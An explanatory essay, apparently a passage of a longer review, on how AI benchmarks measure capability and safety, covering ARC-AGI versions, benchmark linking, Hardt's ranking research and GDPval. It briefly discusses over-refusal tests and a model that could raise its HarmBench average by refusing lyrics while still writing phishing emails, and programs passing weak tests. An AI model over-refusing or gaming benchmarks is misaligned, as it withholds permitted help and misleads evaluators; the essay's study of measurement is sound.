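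Ai2 also found that single benchmarks can measure different things. In WildJailbreak, results on harmful prompts mostly reflected the safety dimension, while results on harmless prompts, which test for over-refusal, mostly reflected reasoning. In HarmBench, results on requests for help with crimes such as phishing reflected safety much more than results on requests for copyrighted song lyrics. A model could therefore improve its HarmBench average by refusing to reproduce lyrics while remaining just as willing to write a phishing email. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also reports that one dimension is too few for HarmBench, though it was unclear what the additional dimensions represent.

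The number of dimensions found in an analysis depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ai2 started with six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks and found one dimension for each group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed only safety benchmarks and found three dimensions. Neither result establishes how many kinds of safety there are. The models in Ai2's analysis were also all open-weight and released no later than March 2025.

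### Labels and items

Someone choosing a model for a particular job can read the benchmark items directly, but large collections contain tens of thousands of them. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user describes a task, a language model writes a few sample questions about it, and the tool finds the most similar real items. Another model then removes any that are clearly off topic.

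In searches for items about writing functions in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high score for "code generation" on these benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about a couple of languages, which fits with SWE-bench's exclusive use of Python projects. The gap was much smaller for fiction, where 76% of the results for fantasy stories were relevant, compared with 52% for historical fiction.

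A language model was used to classify results as relevant or not, so the percentages are approximate. Ten practitioners rated results from other searches, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's was only 0.15 to 0.50, depending on the type of search. An ordinary keyword search gave the same general pattern, so the search method is less likely to explain the gaps.

Diddee and colleagues also tested whether items on the same subject ranked eight models in the same order. For some subjects they did, but for others the order partly reversed. On Hindu religion, the models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz about the gods ranked near the bottom on items that asked them to continue a passage about studying ancient Hinduism. To allow for chance, the team took a random sample of the original benchmark's items, equal in number to the items the search had found, and measured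 how closely its ranking agreed with the full benchmark's. The reversals were larger than small samples would explain.

When the team read the items, it found three recurring causes. Sometimes the format or scoring changed, as it did for Hindu religion. Sometimes two benchmarks used the same word for different tasks. One "puzzle" item is a question about how many non-gold objects lie to the right of a pencil, while another is a user's request for help with a first crossword. In other cases, one benchmark tested a skill directly and another set it in a practical situation, such as explaining an algorithm to a job interviewer. The team kept any subject whose items people rated at least partly relevant on average, so some reversals may come from loosely related items.

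### What weak agreement can mean

Bad measurement is one possible cause of weak agreement. If random error affects two tests of the same construct, the highest correlation they can be expected to reach is

√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that a repeat of the test would reproduce. Two tests with a reliability of 0.5 would have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Diddee and colleagues' random samples serve as a check for this. Desai and colleagues removed the benchmarks that barely separated models, but didn't adjust the remaining correlations for reliability, so random error could account for some of the weak agreement.

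Two benchmarks can also disagree because their designers chose different but reasonable definitions. Several of the bias benchmarks penalise a model for treating groups differently. Another asks whether the model treats people differently when the context calls for it, for example where the law does. A model that always ignores group membership could do well on the first kind and badly on the second, without any fault in either. (This example needs some caution, because the listed instructions for the second benchmark told models to ignore protected characteristics, which seems to defeat its purpose.)

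A third possibility is that the construct has parts that needn't be correlated. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total would be just as useful if those signs were unrelated, because doctors need to know about a problem with any of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a similar point about safety benchmarks, which cover different harms, so their scores can't be expected to agree as scores on tests of one ability would. That is a fair defence of the individual benchmarks. But if a model's refusal to help with weapons is a poor predictor of whether it leaks personal data, a good result on one benchmark can't replace a result on the other, and a company that reports only one has not shown that its model is "safe".

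The correlation is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires reading each benchmark's definition and items and measuring its reliability.

### What strong agreement can mean

Two reasoning benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9 may both be measuring general ability or skill at multiple-choice questions rather than reasoning. The correlation is better evidence that they both measure reasoning if it holds across question formats and among models of similar general ability. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every trait by every method, so that researchers could separate the effects of trait and method. Benchmark designers have rarely done this, and Desai and colleagues had to work with whatever combinations of trait and method existed.

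Refusal strictness does better on these checks than most constructs. Models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on over-refusal tests. General ability can't easily explain this, since more capable models should do better on both. A shared format can't easily explain it either, because language models judge the answers on both kinds of test, yet the rankings still run in opposite directions.

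## Why are scores hard to compare over time?

Benchmark scores may rise over time because models have improved. They can also change because the benchmark has new items, its name now refers to a different ability, researchers run the test differently, or models have trained on the items or very similar ones.

Keeping one test forever would avoid some of these changes, but the test would stop being useful. Esposito and Zhang express this as a formula for how well an item separates the leading models:

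discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, so an item provides little information once it is easy for every leading model. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become through training or deliberate optimisation. Keeping an old test preserves an unbroken series of scores, but they eventually stop being informative, and replacing the test starts a new series.

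### Telling the four changes apart

Correcting a benchmark's faulty items can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and lists the second version separately. If no model gets credit for faulty items, a model that solves 70% of the sound ones scores about 40% on the first version. It might then score 70% on a corrected version. Running the same model on both versions would reveal this effect, since any difference beyond chance must come from the items.

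A new definition of the construct is harder to detect, since the same models might score lower on the new test simply because its questions are more difficult. Better evidence would be a change in the ranking of models with similar general ability, if the change is larger than chance would produce. Reading the designers' definitions takes less work and is enough to find the obvious cases.

To measure the effect of a new setup, researchers can keep the model and the items fixed and change only the prompt, the surrounding software or the amount of reasoning allowed. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how widely scores can vary under one model name. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at a medium setting. A chart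 that labelled all three results "o3" would seem to show one model getting worse, even though both the model and the spending had changed.

Researchers can detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's items by writing new items of the same kind and comparing scores, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. This works less well if the developer has trained the model on huge numbers of similar items, because scores on the new items will rise too. Testing the ability in an unfamiliar format would then reveal more, but the new format might also test a different ability.

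### Three benchmarks called ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each item shows a few coloured grids and what they turn into, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two newer versions share the name.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tested | Fluid intelligence: solving new problems without special training | The same, with more demanding combinations of rules | Agentic intelligence: exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning |
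| Item | Grid puzzle with worked examples | Grid puzzle with worked examples | Turn-based game with no instructions |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Efficiency compared with people |

Chollet and colleagues made the second version partly because the first was vulnerable to brute force. Entrants in a 2020 competition had together solved 49% of its private puzzles, mostly with programs that searched through large numbers of possible rules. For the second version, the team and its partners wrote new puzzles and added unused ones from earlier work. They tested the puzzles on 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two had solved, wholly or in part. They also removed puzzles that one program could probably solve together. The format and basic definition stayed the same, so the main change was in the puzzles.

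The third version of ARC-AGI changed much more. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games designed by an in-house studio, 110 of them private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the controls do.

For each level that a model completes, the score is essentially

(actions a person needed / actions the model needed)<sup>2</sup>

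with a cap for models that are much more efficient than people. The human figure comes from a roughly middling performer among those who finished the level. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions gets 25%. A score of 70% could mean that a model finished everything with about 20% more actions than the human figure, or that it was very efficient on most levels and failed the rest. On the earlier versions, 70% simply meant that it had solved 70% of the puzzles.

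All three versions avoid language and specialised knowledge, are meant to be feasible for people without training, and use private items for official scores. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, calls the third version the first major change of format since 2019 and says it requires new capabilities, including exploration and memory.

The foundation presents this as consistent with its purpose, which is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. That goal is reasonable, but a test of whatever AI still does badly has to change as AI improves, so its scores can't form one long trend.

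### What the ARC-AGI scores show

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The table lists them beside earlier scores from ARC Prize.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
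| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The best models' rise from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months is on one version of the benchmark, and it is far too large to be chance. Entries to the foundation's annual competition, which run offline, improved similarly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before.

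It is less clear how much of this rise reflects better reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles of this kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the private set would be new to the model, even if nobody had seen any of the set's items. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it.

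Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt didn't mention colours or the benchmark's name. This strongly suggests that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much this affected the model's score, and some exposure was to be expected because the foundation publishes training puzzles.

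Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. That also reflects a real change in what models can do, even if the standard setup was slightly different by November. In March, a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software let a model carry forward the notes it chose to keep. These may be two descriptions of the same setup. Even if they aren't, a small difference in note-taking seems unlikely to explain most of a 70-point gain.

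The same model scored 70.3% and 100%, so the difference is due to the setup. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. This can raise scores more than extra reasoning does. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best score on the standard one (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

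Many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard setup. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. The headline is therefore right about the comparison but a little harsh on the model.

The adapted score is also legitimate, and it is the better guide for anyone whose own software preserves the model's reasoning in the same way. A score from a setup built around particular games is much weaker evidence. In the foundation's early tests, software from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

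Scores on different versions of a benchmark can't be meaningfully subtracted from one another. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and its 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how much worse it is at games than at puzzles, because the scoring rules differ. The drop from o3's 3% in May 2025 to the leading models' scores below 1% in March 2026 reflects a change of test, not a decline in the models.

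### Linking two tests

If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, researchers can use those models to put all the scores on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their method uses the formula from item response theory, but treats each benchmark as if it were one large item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

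C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, the equivalent of an item's discrimination.

In an invented example, four models were released in the order A, B, C, D. Only B and C took both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | – | 73% | 3 |

Setting the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on that test then correspond to capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 under the formula. Model C gets 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2. Model B is one unit less capable and gets 27%, which fits a slope of 1. Model D gets 73% on the new test, so its capability is 3, one unit above the test's difficulty.

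In raw scores, models appear to have improved from 50% to 73%. The improvement is much larger on the common scale, since D's expected score is 95% on the old test and A's is only 12% on the new one.

Real data have many more gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scores that do overlap also have to be informative. Seven systems had taken both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by May 2025, but none scored above 3% on the second, and Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise. If the two tests had equal slopes, ARC-AGI-2 would be 2.5 units harder than ARC-AGI-1 based on one system's results and 3.9 units harder based on another's. Those estimates differ by about as much as the capabilities of a model that scores 50% on a test and one that scores 80%.

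Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To avoid uninformative scores, it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index also shows why progress can look fast on one test and slow on another. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

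### One number for every skill

All of this assumes that each model has a single capability that determines its scores on every test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and made it for simplicity. It works reasonably well because scores on most capability benchmarks rise together, as the evidence for a general factor shows.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that skills in different domains improve together only because AI companies work on each domain separately and make sure that every release improves in all of them. That would make linking more fragile, because the skills would keep improving together only as long as companies kept working on all of them.

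Suppose, in the example above, that the old test consists of puzzles and the new one of games. Model D is no better at puzzles than model C, but its developer has trained it heavily on games. D gets 73% on the new test, which corresponds to a capability of 3 on the scale and a predicted score of 95% on the old test. It would actually get 88% on the old test. Its improvement at games has been counted as an improvement in general capability, and nobody would notice unless D took both tests.

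With enough overlap, such cases show up as scores that the formula predicts badly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A single number can't represent both patterns, and adding or removing coding tests would change which company seemed to be ahead.

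Linking doesn't correct for changes in setup either. The index takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, and many of its outside sources run different models with different software.

Comparing estimates from different benchmarks can provide a rough check for training exposure. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks whose results leading companies had published with estimates from other benchmarks, on the theory that companies optimise for the tests they advertise. Estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For comparison, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. The study used only about ten benchmarks of each kind, so it could have missed moderate exposure.

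### Replacing the tests that models pass

Designers usually replace a mastered benchmark with one that current models fail. The new test may be a harder version of the old one, in which case linking can put their scores on a common scale if enough models get middling scores on both. But Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* argues that the old formula of short, text-only, easily graded questions is obsolete for reasoning tests, and recommends relaxing one of those features, for instance by adding images or using longer tasks. Such tests differ from the old ones in kind as well as difficulty.

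Linking can't distinguish a missing skill from a lack of general capability. If every current model fails a test because none has learned to explore an unfamiliar game, the formula rates the test as very difficult. When developers later teach models to explore, the gain counts as general capability. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results can correct those estimates, which is one reason Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's value may shift even when its own scores haven't changed. But more results can't correct for a skill that the tests no longer cover.

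The index still includes several benchmarks from before 2020, but they provide almost no information about new models, which would all score close to 100%. The estimates for leading models therefore depend mostly on recent tests. Designers often choose these tests, like individual items, because models were failing them. This could exaggerate progress, because developers also focus on the weaknesses that benchmarks are built to test. It could also hide progress on skills that nobody tests any more, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain.

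Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random in each of 100 trials. The estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on any few benchmarks. The trials don't test for a shift in the whole collection, because a random selection from a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way.

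The same uncertainty affects Ho and colleagues' finding that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. *General capability*, an online essay, objects that benchmarks are largely a response to the models, and mentions this acceleration as an example. Nearly all the models that set new records after autumn 2024 were built to reason at length before answering, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Some of the acceleration may therefore be specific to those skills. But progress also sped up by a similar amount in 2024 on a separate measure, based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. That measure used mainly software tasks, so it is stronger evidence of a real acceleration in software than in other areas.

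Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't settle the question because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

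## Can a benchmark be useful without a representative sample or an agreed definition?

A benchmark with unrepresentative items and a disputed definition of what it measures can still show which of two training methods works better, and these comparisons have driven a great deal of progress. Such a benchmark isn't enough to show that a model can do a particular job or is safe to release.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt studies why flawed benchmarks have worked so well. He makes his argument in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026), and summarises it in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual complaints, such as that benchmarks encourage gaming and transfer poorly to the real world, writing, "All of this is true." According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science,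 Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable. He is puzzled that they didn't fail. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but AI researchers put theirs online and competed on the same items for years, and image recognition still improved enormously.

### Rankings that survive a change of items

Hardt argues that benchmarks are good at ranking models even when the scores themselves mean little. Accuracy seldom carries over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does. Recht and colleagues had already found this when they rebuilt ImageNet with similar photographs. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the order would also hold on a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it.

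ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet's main version, with 1,000 categories and about 1,000 images in each. Its categories are arbitrary and none of them appear in ImageNet, which has 147 categories of dog. People checked ImageNet's labels, but software picked ImageNot's images from a huge web crawl by matching captions to dictionary definitions, so ImageNot's labels are much less accurate.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as the worst.

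Random labelling errors are a simple example of a flaw that lowers scores without changing the order. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model's answer never happens to match a wrong label, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy

With a quarter of the labels wrong, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 72% would score 60% and 54%. The better model still scores higher, though the smaller gap takes more images to detect. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summary of work by Hardt's group, reports that when annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per image is best, which leaves more money for extra images.

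ImageNot is strong evidence that a convenience sample can rank designs correctly. It is much weaker evidence that definitions don't matter, because ImageNot and ImageNet set the same task, choosing the right noun for a picture. Rankings are less stable when the definition changes. Desai and colleagues, for example, found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models very differently.

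The nine designs were also milestones from about a decade of research, so many of the gaps between them were large. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that similar models can have overlapping error bars. Zheng and Yang also found that the order of nearly tied language models changed easily.

Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show whether a model is good enough. If an application needs 80% accuracy, the best design passes on ImageNet and fails on ImageNot, although it ranks first on both. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against assuming that their result also holds for scores used to measure a model's capabilities.

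### A shared test for comparing methods

Researchers can use a common test to find out which method performs better without agreeing on what it means to see or to understand speech. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency. It showed that the most advanced AI systems of the time did no better than statistical methods people had dismissed as "dumb". That result would be embarrassing even if the test items didn't represent all human speech.

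Researchers can also use a small shared test to try out ideas with little computing power. They often tested new designs on CIFAR-10's small pictures of frogs, trucks and other objects before scaling up the promising ones to ImageNet. The website Papers With Code counted more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results.

This history suggests that benchmarks helped AI progress, but Hardt calls their success a "hindsight observation". We have no history of AI without benchmarks for comparison, and faster chips and larger datasets would have helped anyway.

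The comparison was also fairer on ImageNet, because everyone who competed trained on the same photographs, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because it was trained on more material relevant to the test. They don't regard this as cheating, since the material needn't include any test items.

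One remedy is to let every model cram equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs ranked the same way − share ranked in opposite ways

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically agreed on 76% of pairs when the team tested the models as released, and on 88% after the extra training. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from about 78% to 92%. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks with the same label therefore seems to come from unequal preparation, even when the benchmarks measure similar things.

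After the extra training, benchmarks on different subjects agreed about as well as benchmarks on the same subject, so the ranking mostly reflected general potential. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a general factor linked to size would produce much of that agreement. The method also identifies the best model to adapt, but many buyers need to know how a model performs as released.

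When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top, as Hardt points out. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the overall ranking averages their places. A's average is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place there, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, though neither model's scores have changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but only by assuming that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another.

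### Prediction without a definition

If a score reliably predicts something useful, people can use it without agreeing on what it measures. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Few people would define reasoning or medical knowledge that way, but Zhang and colleagues found that when models without chat training were given extra training, their perplexity beforehand predicted how well they did on the benchmarks afterwards.

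That is a good reason to use perplexity when choosing a model to adapt for similar tests, but it doesn't show that perplexity predicts how well a model will handle customer complaints. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a case in which plausible predictions failed. Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological tests designed for people. The models' scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, much as the theory behind the tests would predict. But for both sexism and racism, ranking the models by their test scores and ranking them by how they behaved in related tasks gave opposite results. Someone who chose the model with the least sexist test answers might have got one of the more sexist models in practice.

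Testing whether a benchmark predicts mistakes in practice requires several models with different scores. If a law firm tries one assistant on 400 requests, it learns a lot about that assistant, but it has only one benchmark score to compare with the results. To test the benchmark, the firm would have to try several such assistants on the same requests.

### When two sound steps don't join

Kane compared an argument from test scores to a bridge, which fails if one span fails. Reynolds adds that two sound spans may not meet. Here is an argument for buying a legal research assistant, adapted from one of his examples:

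1. The model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, so it is good at legal reasoning.
2. When an assistant is good at legal reasoning and lawyers check its drafts, the final memos are reliable.
3. Therefore, this model's memos will be reliable once lawyers have checked them.

Both premises could come from careful studies and still use "legal reasoning" to mean different things. Suppose the benchmark supplied the relevant legal texts with each question, while the assistants in the second study had to find the texts themselves. Suppose also that a memo in the second study counted as reliable if its citations were genuine, and that lawyers caught 99% of the invented ones. Neither study checked whether the assistant had found all the cases that mattered. If it misses a decisive case in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos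 will be defective even though both studies were accurate.

A reader can detect this kind of failure by comparing what the two studies tested. Reynolds suggests checking that five things match at each join: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. His second kind of failure is harder to spot because all five can match.

Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 requests, and the same lawyers review all the drafts. The assistant with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts and the other produces 50, so the benchmark correctly predicts which assistant writes better drafts. The lawyers catch 54 of the 60 defective drafts, or 90%. That rate covers both assistants' drafts combined, so it doesn't establish that only one of the better assistant's 100 drafts would still be defective after review.

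| | Higher benchmark score | Lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 50 |
| Defective memos expected if review catches 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Defects that lawyers actually catch | 4 | 50 |
| Defective memos that remain | 6 | 0 |

In this invented example, the weaker assistant's defects are all made-up citations, which lawyers find when they look them up. Six of the better assistant's ten defects are missing cases, which lawyers overlook. The assistant with the better benchmark score and the better drafts therefore ends up with the worse memos. If review never introduces new defects, the correct calculation is

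P(defective memo | score) = P(defective draft | score) × P(review misses the defect | defective draft, score)

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term is 60% for the better assistant, not the overall 10%. Using the overall figure is safe only if the benchmark score carries no further information about whether lawyers will catch a defect.

One could object that this only restates the need for true premises, and Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework already allows for the point. In practice, though, a developer runs the benchmark, someone else studies human review, and often nobody is responsible for checking whether their findings can be combined. Counting missing cases and invented citations separately would fix this example, but only if the people who ran the studies kept those details.

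Reynolds's examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen. He does mention a real example, in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

### When the task is the target

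A firm that tests its own finished memos doesn't need to know whether the model is good at "legal reasoning", because the firm is testing the task it cares about. The same is true of a revision app that a company tests on a licensing exam, and of a program that only has to reproduce an older program's outputs, if the test compares those outputs.

Such a test needs much less of a definition, but the choice of items matters more. In another hypothetical example from Reynolds, an Ontario firm tests an assistant on two kinds of employment-law request, using 200 past requests of each kind. The firm will accept defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos.

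For requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 1 of 200 memos has a defect. The upper 95% confidence bound is 2.35%, so the firm can use the assistant for these requests. For requests about how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 18 of 200 memos have defects, so the firm can't use it for those. If the firm had used a convenient batch of files in which 90% of the requests were about termination clauses, the expected defect rate would have been about 1.4%, and the firm could easily have missed the problem with the other requests.

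The target can also be narrower than it looks. SWE-bench Pro showed that a program can pass weak tests without being correct. Jobs are even harder to test directly. Epoch AI observes that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, and its polling suggests that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, is closer to a test of a whole job. It avoids most questions about what "running a business" means, but it is a sample of one.

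### What each use requires

Buyers can depend more on a ranking if it covers complete products. In a study of agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A company that buys one of these combinations can rely on its rank for similar tasks, but the rankings are a much less reliable guide for a company that plans to put the model into its own software.

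To track progress, a benchmark needs to be stable more than it needs to be perfect. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that scores can help rank models loosely and mark milestones, but that their units are unreliable. A rise from 40% to 50% need not represent as much progress as a rise from 80% to 90%.

Certifying safety is the most demanding use. If a model passes all 200 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 15,000 failures in a million requests. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, so a representative sample of ordinary use would miss the cases they look for. Epoch AI adds that if a model can improve with practice after release, tests before release can't put a limit on what it can do. By August 2026, models had shown little if any such improvement in Epoch AI's own test,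 which uses a long strategy board game.

The same safety benchmark may still be good enough to compare two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The table therefore groups benchmarks by use rather than by subject.

| Use | How representative the items need to be | How much agreement the definition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing training methods | Low, if the mix doesn't favour one method, the models had equal preparation and the gap is clear | Low: the teams only need the same task and scoring rule |
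| Choosing a product | High for the buyer's own work, low for anyone else's | Low: the buyer decides what counts as success |
| Tracking progress | Moderate: the mix should stay the same, or researchers should link the old and new tests | Moderate: the definition should stay fixed, and a claim about "reasoning" in general needs wider agreement |
| Certifying safety | Very high, with extra coverage of rare and hostile cases | High: the certifier and the people at risk need to agree on what counts as harm and how much is acceptable |

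## How could items be sampled and capabilities defined better?

A designer needs a better list of items to draw a better sample. For many kinds of work, realistic sources include inventories of what people do in their jobs, records of what users ask, and programs that generate items to a specification. Defining capabilities better mostly requires designers to explain more fully what a test leaves out and to make more modest claims about what it shows.

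### Lists of tasks at work

To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, after weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations (one short of the 45 the rule implies), whose workers earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

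Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 items for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each item has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The writers matched each request to an O\*NET task so that the team could check how much of the occupation the items covered.

Anyone can inspect the rules for choosing occupations or rerun them with a different cut-off, which nobody could do with MMLU's choice of 57 subjects. The last step is weaker because the professionals decided which pieces of work to submit, and presumably favoured work that was easy to share and describe. Other professionals rated how representative each item was, which should catch odd choices but can't reveal what is missing. A stricter designer could leave much less room for selective submission by drawing O\*NET tasks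 at random, giving common tasks a higher chance, and asking randomly chosen members of the occupation for their most recent piece of work of that kind.

GDPval also leaves out physical work and anything that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each request supplies the full context, whereas at work people often have to find out what the task is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The paper states these exclusions, but they still limit what a score can mean. A model could match the professionals on every item for an occupation and still be unable to handle a phone call with an angry client.

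GDPval has few items for any one occupation. If a model's work beats the professional's on half of 30 items, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points, even if the items were randomly sampled. The public version has only five items per occupation, too few to learn much about any of them. Occupations also count equally regardless of how many people work in them, though the results could be reweighted by employment or wages. GDPval is therefore much better evidence about self-contained digital work in general than about a particular profession.

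### Records of real use

A company that runs a chatbot has a complete list of what its users have asked, and it can draw from that list at random. Kawano and colleagues mention that Pinterest already uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its rules.

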